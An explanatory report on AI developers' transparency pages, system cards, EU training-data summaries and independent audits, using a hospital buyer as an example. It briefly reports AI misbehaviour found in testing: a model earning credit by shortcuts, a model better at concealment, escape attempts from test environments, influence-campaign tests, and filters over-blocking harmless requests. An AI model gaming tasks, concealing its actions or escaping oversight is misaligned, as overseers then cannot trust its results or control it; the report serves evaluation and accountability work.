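# AI developers' transparency pages, and why buyers and regulators still need independent testing and standard documentation

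## Three sources of evidence about an AI model

A hospital that wants software to summarise patient notes, or a ministry that wants help with letters from the public, may buy access to a large language model, a program that learns to produce text by training on very large amounts of it. The buyer then has to judge a product that it did not make and cannot easily inspect. Some developers help by publishing a transparency page, a web page that gathers summary facts about their own models. Anthropic's Transparency Hub, for example, gives each Claude model's release date, a short description of its training and a selection of safety test results.

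In *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for outside checks on the leading AI companies, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) observe that people who choose an AI system typically combine the company's own assessments with those of third parties. The company has inside knowledge of its system but also has a stake in the results. Third parties may have no such stake, but they often lack the access they need to judge the risk.

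The hospital has to decide which claims it can accept from the developer's page and which need another source. It can safely take a release date from the company. A statement that the model rarely misleads its users is harder to accept, because it rests on a test that the company designed, ran and chose to publish. Nobody can know how well the model summarises the hospital's own patient notes until somebody has tried it on them. The evidence comes from three sources: what developers publish in a form of their own choosing, documentation that follows a common template, and tests or audits by outsiders.

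### Who writes, who asks and who sees the data

In the model report on its hub, Anthropic (2026) says it has "distilled comprehensive technical assessments into accessible highlights" and sends readers to the system card for its complete published results. A system card is the long report that a developer publishes with a model, describing its tests, risks and safeguards. Some developers call this report a "model card", although the model card that researchers proposed in 2019 was a short structured document on a model's uses, performance and limits. Anthropic has used both names on its voluntary commitments page, which had an entry for model cards in an early version (Anthropic, 2024) and one for system cards in the July 2026 version (Anthropic, 2026).

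A system card holds far more detail than a transparency page. But the same company writes both documents, chooses the tests and keeps the raw data, so if the two agree, the hospital learns only that the company copied the numbers correctly. Outside testers' findings, which system cards often cite, as Brundage and colleagues point out, are a partial exception because the hospital can look for the tester's own report.

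With standardised documentation, someone other than the developer sets the fields, definitions and level of detail, so that readers can compare models. Without a template, developers differ widely in what they disclose. NTIA, a US government agency for telecommunications and information policy, contrasted OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 with the BigScience project's model card for BLOOMZ. OpenAI declined to give the model's size, its hardware or how it built the dataset, while BigScience's concise card covered use, limitations and training. A template with a field for dataset construction would at least have made OpenAI's omission visible as a blank. However, the developer still fills in the answers, and outsiders usually cannot check them against the underlying records.

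An independent test is one that an organisation outside the developer's control designs, runs and interprets. Anthropic names three outside organisations that have tested its models: the UK AI Security Institute, a government body; the US government's testing centre, formerly the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and now CAISSI; and METR, a research group that measures what AI models can do. Anyone can test a public product, but deeper access requires the developer's cooperation. Brundage and colleagues warn that developers can then substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. An outside organisation's involvement is therefore weak evidence of independence until the reader knows who controlled those decisions. AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, sets minimum conditions for third-party evaluations.

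An audit is an outside check of a developer's claims and practices that draws on non-public information, which can include training processes, governance records and staff interviews. Brundage and colleagues divide auditing into verification and evaluation. Verification checks whether a specific claim is true, such as a figure for the computing power used in training. Evaluation measures or analyses the properties of a model or of the organisation behind it. They also propose four AI Assurance Levels, which grade how much confidence an audit can support.

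Companies use "evaluation" and "assessment" loosely, so a buyer who reads that outsiders have "assessed" a model should ask what they did. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (November 2025) defined third-party assessments as evaluations that confirm claims about safety or add evidence to them. Six months later, the glossary in OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) defined an evaluation as a single test or measurement, and an assessment as a broader judgment that may also rest on documents, interviews and a review of procedures.

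| | Who writes it | Who chooses the questions | Who sees the raw data | Who answers for errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency page | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| System card | Developer, sometimes citing outside testers | Mostly the developer | Developer; outside testers for their own tests | Developer |
| Standardised documentation | Developer | Author of the template | Developer | Developer for the answers, template's author for the fields |
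| Independent test | Outside tester | Outside tester | Tester, for its own results and whatever the developer shares | Tester |
| Audit | Auditor | Auditor, working from the developer's claims and a standard | Auditor, as far as the access terms allow | Auditor for the findings, developer for the claims |

The last column describes responsibility in principle. A developer that publishes a wrong number on its own page should correct it, but unless a law or contract applies, it faces little pressure to do so beyond the risk to its reputation. Auditors are held to account little more than developers are. Brundage and colleagues call for an "auditor of auditors", a body that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, but the field has yet to set one up.

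### From training to a test result

A developer trains a large language model in two broad stages. During pretraining, the model processes an enormous amount of text, and an automatic procedure adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, until it predicts well what comes next. Post-training then turns this predictor into a usable product. Anthropic says it pretrained Claude Sonnet 5.5, a model from September 2026, on large and varied datasets, then did substantial post-training to make it an effective assistant that behaves in line with the company's published values.

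During training, the developer saves versions of the model, called checkpoints, and testers often work on these well before the final version exists. OpenAI's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, a report under the G7 countries' Hiroshima process on AI, describes this kind of testing for GPT-4o. More than 100 external red teamers, people who attack a system to find its faults, had access to several checkpoints over some months before release. The checkpoints differed in how far training and safeguards had progressed. Testing early gave OpenAI time to fix what the red teamers found, but a particular finding may concern a version that no customer has used.

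Release is also gradual. Anthropic says it typically releases a model in three phases, first to its employees, then to select customers, and then step by step to everyone. The product may still change after that, so the hospital needs to know the model's name and which version produced a given result.

Most results on a transparency page come from safety evaluations, which test whether a model can do something harmful or whether it tends to. Testers have to push a model for its best performance to learn whether it could help a person with basic training make a known chemical weapon. Learning whether it flatters users or falsely claims to have finished work requires watching how it behaves in ordinary conditions.

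Elicitation is the effort testers put into getting a model's best performance through prompts, tools and settings, and it can change a score a great deal. OpenAI cites a UK AI Security Institute test of attacks on simulated computer networks. When the institute raised each model's budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the small units of text a model reads and writes), performance improved by up to 59%, and it was still rising at the highest budget. A low score on a dangerous ability may therefore mean that the model lacks the ability, or that the testers stopped early. The difference matters to a buyer worried about misuse, because an attacker may continue past the point where the testers stopped.

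A person, a program or, often, another AI model must also score the answers. For example, Anthropic has one Claude model grade another's answers in its test of political even-handedness. Scoring can go wrong without anyone intending it. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the first results suggested that the model could handle tasks that would take a person about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that the model had earned credit on some tasks by taking shortcuts instead of doing the intended work. Excluding those successes lowered the estimate to about 6 hours.

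Even a test with sound scoring can become a saturated evaluation, meaning that models score so near the maximum that the test no longer separates them. In its documentation for GPT-5, OpenAI described its standard test for forbidden content as "relatively saturated" and no longer a useful signal of small changes. The hospital can learn from a near-perfect score on such a test that a model meets a basic standard, but not which of two such models to choose.

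### Where transparency pages came from

Transparency pages grew out of promises to governments. In July 2023 seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, made voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* reproduces the text, which commits the companies to report publicly on their systems' "capabilities, limitations, and areas of appropriate and inappropriate use". In addition to this reporting, the companies agreed to security testing "carried out in part by independent experts", PBS reported. In May 2024 the UK government announced a further round of commitments at the AI summit in Seoul, where 16 companies from several regions promised to be open with the public about how they approach the safety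 of the most advanced models.

The White House commitments came with no system for monitoring them. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) later tried to create one in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies on what each had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which the researchers attribute to market forces, but OpenAI earned no point for reporting limitations. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything, so a company that scored zero on another commitment may have kept it without publishing evidence, and outsiders cannot tell whether it did. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies disclose what they did to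 meet each commitment, in a form that others can verify.

MLex's *Anthropic publishes voluntary commitments hub in effort to spur standard-setting dialogue* counted 72 promises from the previous 16 months on Anthropic's new page. An archived copy of the page is dated November 19, 2024 and lists eight sets of commitments, including the White House's and an accord on elections. But the same copy mentions the launch of the Anthropic Economic Index, which the company elsewhere places in February 2025, so Anthropic must have edited the text after the date at the top. The slip is small, but readers need accurate dates to know what a company had disclosed on a given day.

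The full Transparency Hub followed on February 27, 2025. In the launch announcement, Anthropic (2025) gave trust and accountability as reasons and published its first periodic figures on banned accounts, appeals, reports of child abuse material and government requests for data. It also said it wanted a "unified framework" to cover the growing number of initiatives and commitments, each with its own documentation requirements.

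Anthropic soon used the hub this way. In April 2025 it answered the questionnaire of the G7's Hiroshima process, which asks organisations how they manage AI risks. In Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), the answers to 36 of the 39 lettered questions refer the reader to the hub, most with little other text. Later that year the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that rates AI companies on safety, surveyed the company. In one reply in the section on whistleblowing policy of the institute's *FLI Index 2025 Winter Anthropic* (2025), Anthropic again refers to the hub and adds that it expects to share more in the near future.

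This arrangement saves the company work, and it helps readers because one page is easier to keep current than a dozen separate filings. But the G7 report and the hub no longer count as two pieces of evidence, since a ministry that consults both reads the same account twice. The arrangement also makes the questionnaire less useful, because its questions were meant to produce comparable answers and Anthropic responded with links to text it had organised in its own way.

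OpenAI opened its Safety Evaluations Hub on May 14, 2025. The company said that its system cards give safety results at launch, while the hub would let it share them on an ongoing basis. The page covered harmful content, jailbreaks (prompts that try to get around a model's safety training), factual errors, and whether a model correctly prioritizes instructions from different sources. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just published a new safety report on AI development* presented the launch as a response to critics. Developers had released models without safety reports or had published the reports months late, and OpenAI employees had reportedly worried that they lacked the time to test properly. OpenAI said the hub was meant to make its systems' safety performance easier to follow over time and to support transparency across the field. It also said that the hub held only "a subset" of its results. Engadget's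 *OpenAI promises greater transparency on model hallucinations and harmful content* (2025) concluded that nobody can be sure the page includes every problem the company knows about, because OpenAI runs the tests and decides what to share.

By late 2026, OpenAI was gathering its disclosures on a page titled *Deployment safety*. The page lists system cards for new models and addenda for later changes, including one dated October 29, 2026 for GPT-6 Luna. A buyer who read only that model's original card would have missed the update.

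## What a transparency page says about a model

Anthropic's Transparency Hub has three parts: a report on its models, figures on banned accounts and government requests for data, and a description of the company's voluntary commitments. The model report, dated October 2, 2026, has 19 entries, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) to Claude Haiku 5.5 (October 2026). Each entry has a table of short rows followed by summaries of a few safety tests. The table for Claude Sonnet 5.5 has eight rows, and the hospital's buyer could read it in a few minutes.

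### One entry, row by row

In the first row, Anthropic describes Sonnet 5.5 as a faster, lower-cost complement to Claude Opus 5.5, strongest at well-scoped everyday tasks, fixing bugs and creating polished documents. A buyer learns where the model fits in Anthropic's range, but the row has no price, speed or test result. Such descriptions also go out of date. Anthropic still calls Claude Sonnet 4.5 "our best model for complex agents and coding" on a page with entries for 16 later models.

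Two more rows contain only links. The row for benchmarked capabilities, meaning scores on standard tests of ability, links to a section of the system card. The row for acceptable uses links to Anthropic's Usage Policy, which is the same document for nearly every model. The policy covers what Anthropic forbids, but the hospital still has no statement on whether Sonnet 5.5 is suitable for summarising patient notes, despite the White House commitment to report on appropriate uses.

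The release date is "September 2026". Anthropic dates other documents more exactly. The hub lists "July 2026" for Claude Opus 5, for example, while the cover of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model has July 24. The month is enough for most purposes, but not for a hospital that wants to know whether a faulty summary from mid-September could have come from the new model. The row also has no version number that could help the hospital check.

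The modalities row lists the types of input and output the model supports. Sonnet 5.5 accepts text, dictated speech and images, and produces text and diagrams. The hospital can therefore try it on a scanned letter, but the row doesn't give a maximum document length or list any languages.

This row may describe the product around the model more than the model itself. Anthropic offers some of its most powerful models in two configurations, Fable, which has extra safeguards and is open to everyone, and Mythos, which is limited to approved organisations. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, yet Anthropic lists spoken output for Fable 5 and says Mythos 5 can only produce text. Entries from Opus 5 onwards no longer list spoken output, although the commitments part of the hub, dated July 23, 2026, still includes it. A buyer who needs speech would have to ask whether the feature has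 been removed or is just no longer listed.

In the next row, "Model architecture and training methodology", Anthropic does not disclose the model's architecture, its number of weights, or the computing power used to train it. It only outlines pretraining and post-training, and names "Claude's constitution" as the statement of values behind post-training.

Earlier entries had more detail on training methods. For 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic mentioned word prediction, human feedback and Constitutional AI, its technique for training a model using written principles. For Opus 4.6, in February 2026, it named reinforcement learning from human feedback and from AI feedback, in which judgments by people or another model steer the training. Since Opus 4.7, in April 2026, Anthropic has used the same two sentences for 11 consecutive models, changing only the name, so readers can't use this row to tell those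 models apart.

The last row, on testing, gives the release decision in a few lines. Anthropic says it deployed Sonnet 5.5 with the protections against chemical and biological misuse that it used for Opus 5, "treating it as having CB-1 capabilities", and that "autonomy threat model 1" applies. CB-1 is its label for a model that could give real help to someone with only basic technical training who wants to make a known chemical or biological weapon. The Sonnet 5.5 entry defines CB-1 further down but doesn't define autonomy threat model 1. According to the Opus 4.7 entry, that threat model concerns AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets and some capacity to pursue goals independently and covertly.

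Until February 2026, Anthropic used this row to state an AI Safety Level (ASL), its grade for the protections around a model. Haiku 4.5 had ASL-2 and Opus 4.6 had ASL-3. Some later entries have both an ASL grade and a CB label, and others have only the label. A ministry comparing Haiku 4.5 with Haiku 5.5 would find "ASL-2" in one and "CB-1" in the other, with no table for converting between them.

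The test summaries appear below the rows, and Anthropic chooses different subjects for different models. The Sonnet 5.5 entry covers political even-handedness and honesty. The Haiku 5.5 entry covers election questions and the model's safety as an agent, when it takes actions on a computer as well as answering. The Opus 5.5 entry covers disordered eating and attempts to escape a closed test environment. All three also cover catastrophic risks. A hospital that treats teenagers would want the disordered eating results for all three models, but the hub has them only for Opus 5.5, so the hospital would have to search the other two system cards.

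### The training-data row

This row matters to the hospital because text that users type into one model may help to train the next. Anthropic describes the training data for Sonnet 5.5 as a "proprietary mix" of public material from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data generated by other models. The mix may also include user data that came with feedback or a bug report, or that users had "explicitly permitted" Anthropic to use in training. Anthropic says it cleaned and filtered the data, for example by removing duplicates.

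The row therefore lists only the kinds of source. It does not identify any dataset, any supplier of private data or any model that produced the synthetic text. It also omits the total amount of data and the share of each kind, so a reader cannot tell whether user data made up a tiny or a large part of the mix.

Anthropic's wording on user data has changed repeatedly:

| Entries | Released | What Anthropic says about user data |
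|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | It did not train the model on prompts or outputs from users or customers |
| Claude 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.6 | May 2025 to February 2026 | It used data from users who had opted in |
| Claude Mythos Preview to Claude Sonnet 5 | April to June 2026 | No mention |
| Claude Opus 5, Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 | July to September 2026 | It used "user data", with no condition stated |
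| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | September 2026 | It may have used feedback, bug reports or data that users had permitted |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | October 2026 | It used data from feedback or bugs, or data that users had permitted |

The change after 3.7 Sonnet is substantive, since Anthropic went from denying the use of such data to acknowledging it. The later changes are harder to interpret. Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 came out in the same month, one with the broadest wording and the other with a careful qualification. Anthropic may have trained them on different data, or two people may have described the same practice differently.

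In the commitments part of the hub, Anthropic also says, citing its commercial and consumer terms together, that customers "can choose to opt-out of model training" in their account settings. An opt-out means that the company may use the data of people who do nothing, whereas "explicitly permitted" suggests that it may not. A hospital should not rely on either phrase and needs a contract that states which rule applies before it sends patient notes.

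Anthropic has published more about its training data elsewhere. The *Anthropic Transparency Report*, from CRFM, a Stanford University centre that studies large AI models, quotes the training paragraph of the Claude 4 system card. The hub's Claude 4 entry includes that paragraph's first sentence but leaves out the statement that Anthropic runs a general-purpose web crawler, a program that collects web pages, and that the crawler follows "robots.txt" instructions, which site owners use to ask crawlers to stay away. In a separate notice on model training, Anthropic names the crawler, ClaudeBot, and says it does not enter password-protected pages or bypass CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that sites use to keep programs out.

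Laws have produced two further documents. One is the summary of each model's training content that Anthropic publishes for the European Union on an official template. AI Accountability Lab's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), an assessment by a research group at Trinity College Dublin, found that the summary for that model describes only one individual dataset, CommonCrawl, a public archive of web pages. The hub names none. The lab also criticised Anthropic for not listing the services from which it collected user data or the models that generated its synthetic data.

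California's AB 2013 also requires a training-data disclosure. In *Why is Anthropic's training data disclosure AI-generated?*, Johnston argues from the style and formatting of Anthropic's disclosure that Claude wrote it. A disclosure written by Claude could still be accurate, but Johnston sees this as a sign that Anthropic and its peers do not take the law seriously.

### Rows that come and go

The entry for Opus 5, from July 2026, has 12 rows, while the entry for Opus 5.5, from two months later, has eight. Anthropic dropped the rows for access surfaces (the apps and cloud services that offer the model), guidance on integrating the model into other software, the knowledge cutoff, and the software and hardware used in development. All five entries from September and October 2026 lack these four rows.

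The longer layout had lasted over a year. A stored copy of the hub from June 3, 2025 has the same 12 rows for Claude 4. Every entry in between kept them except those for Mythos Preview, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which each lacked at least one. Anthropic does not explain the shorter version on the hub.

The row on software and hardware is the smallest loss. It named cloud suppliers and programming tools but gave no figures for chips, training hours or energy use. It did show that Anthropic had added Microsoft Azure to Amazon and Google as a supplier by the time of Opus 5. Access surfaces mattered more to purchasers, because a ministry may be able to buy a model only through a cloud company it already has a contract with. That information is easy to find elsewhere; Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, for example, lists the three cloud services that offer Fable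 5.2.

The most serious omission from the Opus 5.5 entry is the knowledge cutoff, the date up to which a model's knowledge is most extensive and reliable. A hospital needs this date to judge whether the model is likely to know about a recent change in a drug's recommended dose. The entry's training paragraph has no date either. Older entries had both a cutoff and a date in the training paragraph, and the cutoff for Opus 5 was May 2026.

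Even when the page included the row, its content could change. In the June 2025 copy, Anthropic gave Claude 4 a knowledge cutoff of March 2025 and described its knowledge as most extensive and reliable up to that month. The October 2026 version gives March 2025 as the end of the training data and January 2025 as the limit of reliable knowledge. The correction is useful because training data may contain too little text about the last few months it covers. But Anthropic did not mark it as a correction, so a hospital that copied the first date into its records in 2025 would have no reason to check the page again.

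System cards record corrections better than the hub's model report does. The card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 includes a dated list of changes. On June 25, 2026, Anthropic (2026) corrected the executive summary's description of alignment risk (the risk that a model behaves in ways the company did not intend) from "low" to "very low". It also admitted that it had described a grading change that was not yet in place when it ran the tests behind the published scores. The hub's model report has a single date at the top for all 19 entries and no list of changes.

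Some mistakes remain on the page. Anthropic attributes the test summaries in the Sonnet 5 entry to "our Claude 4.8 system card". In the Opus 4.5 entry, it reports that Opus 4.5 performed as well as or better than Opus 4.5. The Fable 5.1 entry has a paragraph under "Agentic Coding" about how Mythos 5 did in "both scenarios", but no scenarios appear there. The same paragraph is in the Mythos 5 entry, where the scenarios are two simulated campaigns to manipulate public opinion. A reader of the Fable 5.1 entry could easily mistake the paragraph for a coding result.

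New models can also be missing from a transparency page. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9, 2026, according to Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026). On November 30, three weeks later, the hub still had no entry for either, although a system card existed. Denar's *Anthropic шокираше*, a Macedonian news report, quotes the card's statement that Mythos 5.2 was better at concealment than earlier Claude models in several tests. Anthropic can add entries faster than this, since Haiku 5.5, an October release, already has an entry on the page dated October 2.

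The delay has practical consequences for Fable users because the safeguards affect which model answers a question. In the Fable 5 entry, Anthropic explains that automatic filters look for certain subjects, including biology and chemistry. When they find one, Anthropic's apps pass the request to the most recent Opus model and tell the user. Anthropic concedes that the filters sometimes flag harmless requests. Mediasat reports that, according to Anthropic, Fable 5.2 blocks about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1. A hospital laboratory would want to know how often its requests would go to Opus, but the hub doesn't give that rate for any version of Fable.

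### Bans, government requests and commitments

The second part of the hub concerns users. In the version dated July 23, 2026, Anthropic reports that it banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans. The first figures, for the second half of 2024, were much lower:

| Period | Banned accounts | Appeals | Bans overturned |
|---|---|---|---|
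| July to December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 |
| January to June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 |

In between, bans fell to 690,000 in the first half of 2025 and rose to 1.45 million in the second half. The latest figure is almost eight times that. More users, better detection or a wave of fake accounts could each explain the jump, but Anthropic doesn't give the total number of accounts or a breakdown of bans by reason.

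Anthropic has also widened what it counts as grounds for a ban. In August 2025 it mentioned only violations of its Usage Policy, but the 2026 text adds breaches of its terms of service and its policy on supported regions. An account closed because its owner lives in an unsupported country now counts alongside one used to write malicious software, so the total number of bans is a poor measure of dangerous use.

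Anthropic overturned bans in about 4% of appeals in late 2024 and about 11% in early 2026. It may be making more mistakes or reviewing appeals more generously. The hub doesn't report how many of the 42,000 accounts belonged to organisations or how long they waited, which a hospital that depends on the service would want to know.

Anthropic also made 15,079 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, an American clearing house for reports of child exploitation, in the first half of 2026. Hash matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known abuse images, accounted for 12,614 of them. A program that recognises new images accounted for 2,018, and 193 concerned other matters such as grooming. These three categories add up to 14,825, 254 short of the total, and the page does not explain the difference.

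The hub links to separate half-yearly reports on government requests. The July 2026 version had enforcement figures up to June 2026, but its latest report on requests ended in December 2025. Anthropic publishes figures on US national security requests once a year, after a one-year delay. For 2024 it reported "0-99" letters, orders and directives, aimed at 0 to 99 accounts, so a foreign ministry worried about American access to its data cannot tell whether there were any requests.

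The third part of the hub covers voluntary commitments. Anthropic groups its practices by theme, such as risk assessment, cybersecurity and public awareness, and lists the agreements that theme relates to under each heading, including the G7's code of conduct and the Seoul commitments. This makes it easy to see where the agreements overlap. Checking whether Anthropic has kept a particular promise is harder, because the evidence may be spread over several headings.

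Much of the text describes the company's general practice rather than what it did for a given model. Anthropic writes that "we may employ the following techniques" before a list that includes red teaming, outside evaluation and testing before release, so the hospital cannot conclude that Anthropic used all of them for Sonnet 5.5. Other items have little to do with safety, such as discounts for non-profit organisations and a package of connectors for small businesses.

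Stored copies of Anthropic's transparency page show how its commitments have changed. In August 2025, Anthropic said its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling catastrophic risks, had thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. By July 2026, the policy's thresholds covered chemical and biological weapons, and the page placed radiological and nuclear threats under the Frontier Compliance Framework, a newer document that Anthropic wrote to meet legal requirements.

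A smaller edit concerns outside testers. In 2025 Anthropic said that external evaluations used settings that kept it from storing any of the content. The 2026 version says they do so "when eligible". A tester with confidential material would want to know who is eligible, but could easily miss the change without comparing the two versions.

### How other developers present their models

OpenAI organises its *Deployment safety* page by document, while Anthropic organises its hub by model. In late November 2026, the OpenAI page's list of recent updates included system cards, addenda and a "model card" for a program that detects child abuse images. Most items had only a title, with no table of common fields, so readers had to open each document to learn basic facts about a model. The titles can also mislead. A buyer interested in GPT-6.1 Terra, for example, has to look in an addendum to the GPT-6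 Astra card. OpenAI covers data requests, content moderation and child safety in separate reports, while Anthropic covers them on its hub.

These layouts differ so much that developers are easiest to compare using the EU's training-data template. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) says the template is meant to make training data more transparent and help people exercise their rights, especially over copyright and personal data. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the template asks for more detail about some kinds of source than others to protect trade secrets.

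Maynard, in *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record*, compared the summaries for 11 models in July 2026. Developers report the amount of text by choosing one of three bands: less than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. Six of the models were in the top band and five in the middle one. The top band included Google's Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, but also SmolLM3-3B, an open model with only three billion weights. The upper end of the middle band is 10,000 times its lower end. The reported band therefore does little to distinguish one developer from another.

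The questions about sources work better. The template asks separately about public datasets, licensed data, other private data from third parties, the developer's own crawling, user data and synthetic data. Meta, OpenAI and xAI answered yes to all six. Swiss AI, which makes the open model Apertus, reported using public datasets and none of the other five. The phrase "public and private datasets" on Anthropic's hub does not distinguish between data licensed from rightsholders and data the company obtained from others, a distinction that matters to publishers.

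A template does not guarantee complete answers. Maynard found that Google had answered only three of the six source questions, and that Microsoft had written prose in answer to some yes-or-no questions. The companies supplied all the answers, which nobody has audited.

Maynard could not find an EU summary for Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, and pointed out that Moonshot needs one only if it has placed the model on the EU market. In its technical report, Moonshot mentions about 15 trillion tokens of mixed text and images, a more precise figure than OpenAI, Google, Meta or xAI gave in their EU summaries.

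| Developer and model | Document | Amount of training data | Kinds of source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Transparency Hub entry | Not given | Public internet, public and private datasets, synthetic data, possibly user data |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | EU summary | More than 10 trillion text tokens | Yes to all six |
| Google, Gemini 3 Pro | EU summary | More than 10 trillion text tokens | Three of the six questions answered |
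| Meta, Muse Spark | EU summary | More than 10 trillion text tokens | Yes to all six |
| xAI, Grok 4.5 | EU summary | More than 10 trillion text tokens | Yes to all six |
| Microsoft, Phi-4 models | EU summary | 1 billion to 10 trillion text tokens | Some answers in prose |
| Moonshot AI, Kimi K2.5 | Technical report | About 15 trillion tokens of text and images | No EU summary found |

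## How a safety result reaches the page

A developer produces a safety score by experiment. It chooses the test, the version of the model, the safeguards around it, how hard to push the model, and who marks the answers. It then chooses which results to print in the system card and which of those to repeat on the transparency page. Even if the developer makes every choice honestly, another reasonable choice could have produced a very different score.

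### Choosing the test

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares a new model, gpt-5-thinking, with its predecessor, o3, on several tests of factual accuracy. On prompts typical of real ChatGPT conversations, with web access, the new model's rate of false claims was 65% lower. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions answered without web access, the share of wrong answers fell only from 46% to 40%, a reduction of 13%. On a third group of tests, which used open-ended questions, OpenAI counted less than a fifth as many errors. OpenAI published all these results, but a one-line summary that cites only one of them could make the improvement look small or huge. None of the tests specifically measures how well a model summarises patient notes.

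The scoring rule also affects which model looks better. On SimpleQA, the older o4-mini answered 24% of questions correctly and the newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22%. But o4-mini answered 75% of the questions incorrectly, against 26% for gpt-5-thinking-mini. These figures imply that gpt-5-thinking-mini declined to answer about half the questions, while o4-mini answered almost all of them. A hospital would want the model that declines to answer when it is unsure, but would pick o4-mini if it compared only accuracy.

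Anthropic weighs right answers against wrong ones in its own test of factual questions. It reports that Sonnet 5.5 got more questions right than Sonnet 5 but also slightly more wrong, and that the model's combined score was below those of the other Claude models tested. A company that wanted to publish only good news could have reported just the increase in right answers.

For another honesty test, Anthropic had an AI model review about 4,100 simulated sessions for eight kinds of misleading behaviour. It scored each behaviour in every session, even where the behaviour was unlikely to come up. Suppose flattery could arise in only 410 sessions and the tested model flattered the user in 41 of them. The rate would be 10% where flattery was possible and 1% overall. Anthropic says these scores are most useful for comparing models.

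A developer also decides how hard a test is. Many of the results in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) come from conversations the company selected because its existing models did not yet handle them well. OpenAI says the error rates do not represent average use. The selection also tends to favour a new model, because the conversations were chosen for older models' weaknesses and may expose few of the new model's own. OpenAI likewise expected earlier models to score lower on its fixed set of jailbreaks, because automated attackers had written the prompts to defeat those models. To check that Astra had not just learned to resist familiar attacks, the company took half of the prompts from an attacker it had kept out of training.

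Developers replace tests that have become too easy, or "saturated". The GPT-5 card reported results from a harder test set for forbidden content alongside the saturated one, which OpenAI said it planned to drop. By the time of the Astra card, OpenAI had also retired two tests of prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material such as an email or web page. Astra scored 99.99% on a test of whether users can override higher-priority instructions, and OpenAI now describes that test as saturated too. Replacing these tests keeps the results informative, but a buyer can no longer follow one score from model to model. OpenAI warns that readers should generally not compare scores across its cards, because its policies, graders and datasets change.

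A saturated result is more worrying in a test of dangerous ability, because the test can no longer show that the model is below the dangerous level. Anthropic had this problem with Mythos 5.1. A "helpful-only" variant, which lacks the usual safeguards, planned and ran simulated influence campaigns well enough to score in the range associated with one of the company's thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test appeared saturated and used simulated people as targets. That description is fair, but a cautious reader could still treat the score as a warning. In a review of the Opus 5 card, the blogger thezvi complains that Anthropic's autonomy tests are fully saturated and that the company is going on "vibes".

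### Choosing the version and its safeguards

For the Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 card, Anthropic tested the final checkpoint unless it stated otherwise. It used the Mythos 5.1 configuration to measure the model's underlying abilities and the Fable 5.1 configuration to measure what ordinary users would get. The card identifies the configuration in each case. Readers need this information because a dangerous-ability score from Mythos may greatly overstate what a Fable user can do.

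A result from an unfinished version can still be useful. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Haiku 5.5 completed 3.3% of the challenges in a test of multi-stage cyber operations, against 46.1% for Sonnet 5.5 and 67.6% for Opus 5.5. Late changes to Haiku are unlikely to have closed a gap that wide. The version matters more when a score is close to 100%. Haiku 5.5 responded harmlessly to 99.71% of harmful requests when tested with a "near-final" system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a model). Because the failure rate was only 0.29%, a late edit to the prompt could easily have doubled or halved it.

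The system prompt can even change which of two models looks better. Anthropic tests political even-handedness both through its API, the service developers use to build Claude into their own products, and on claude.ai, where its own system prompt applies. Anthropic gives these results:

| | Sonnet 5, API | Sonnet 5.5, API | Sonnet 5, claude.ai | Sonnet 5.5, claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even-handedness | 86.2% | 97.9% | 95.7% | 99.0% |
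| Acknowledging other viewpoints | 45.7% | 41.4% | 52.9% | 60.2% |

On the API, Sonnet 5.5 acknowledged other points of view less often than Sonnet 5, but on claude.ai it did so more often. A company that published results from only one setting could have reported either a decline or an improvement. A ministry that plans to build its own letter-writing tool should use the API figures, because the tool won't have the benefit of Anthropic's system prompt.

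Most published tests also leave out protections that work outside the model. Help Net Security notes that the Haiku 5.5 tests of harmful requests excluded real-time monitoring, and OpenAI ran Astra's main harmful-content tests without its system-level safeguards. Testing without these protections makes the model look less safe than the full product. However, OpenAI kept its under-18 protections on when it tested how Astra treats teenagers, so two scores in the same card can reflect different levels of protection.

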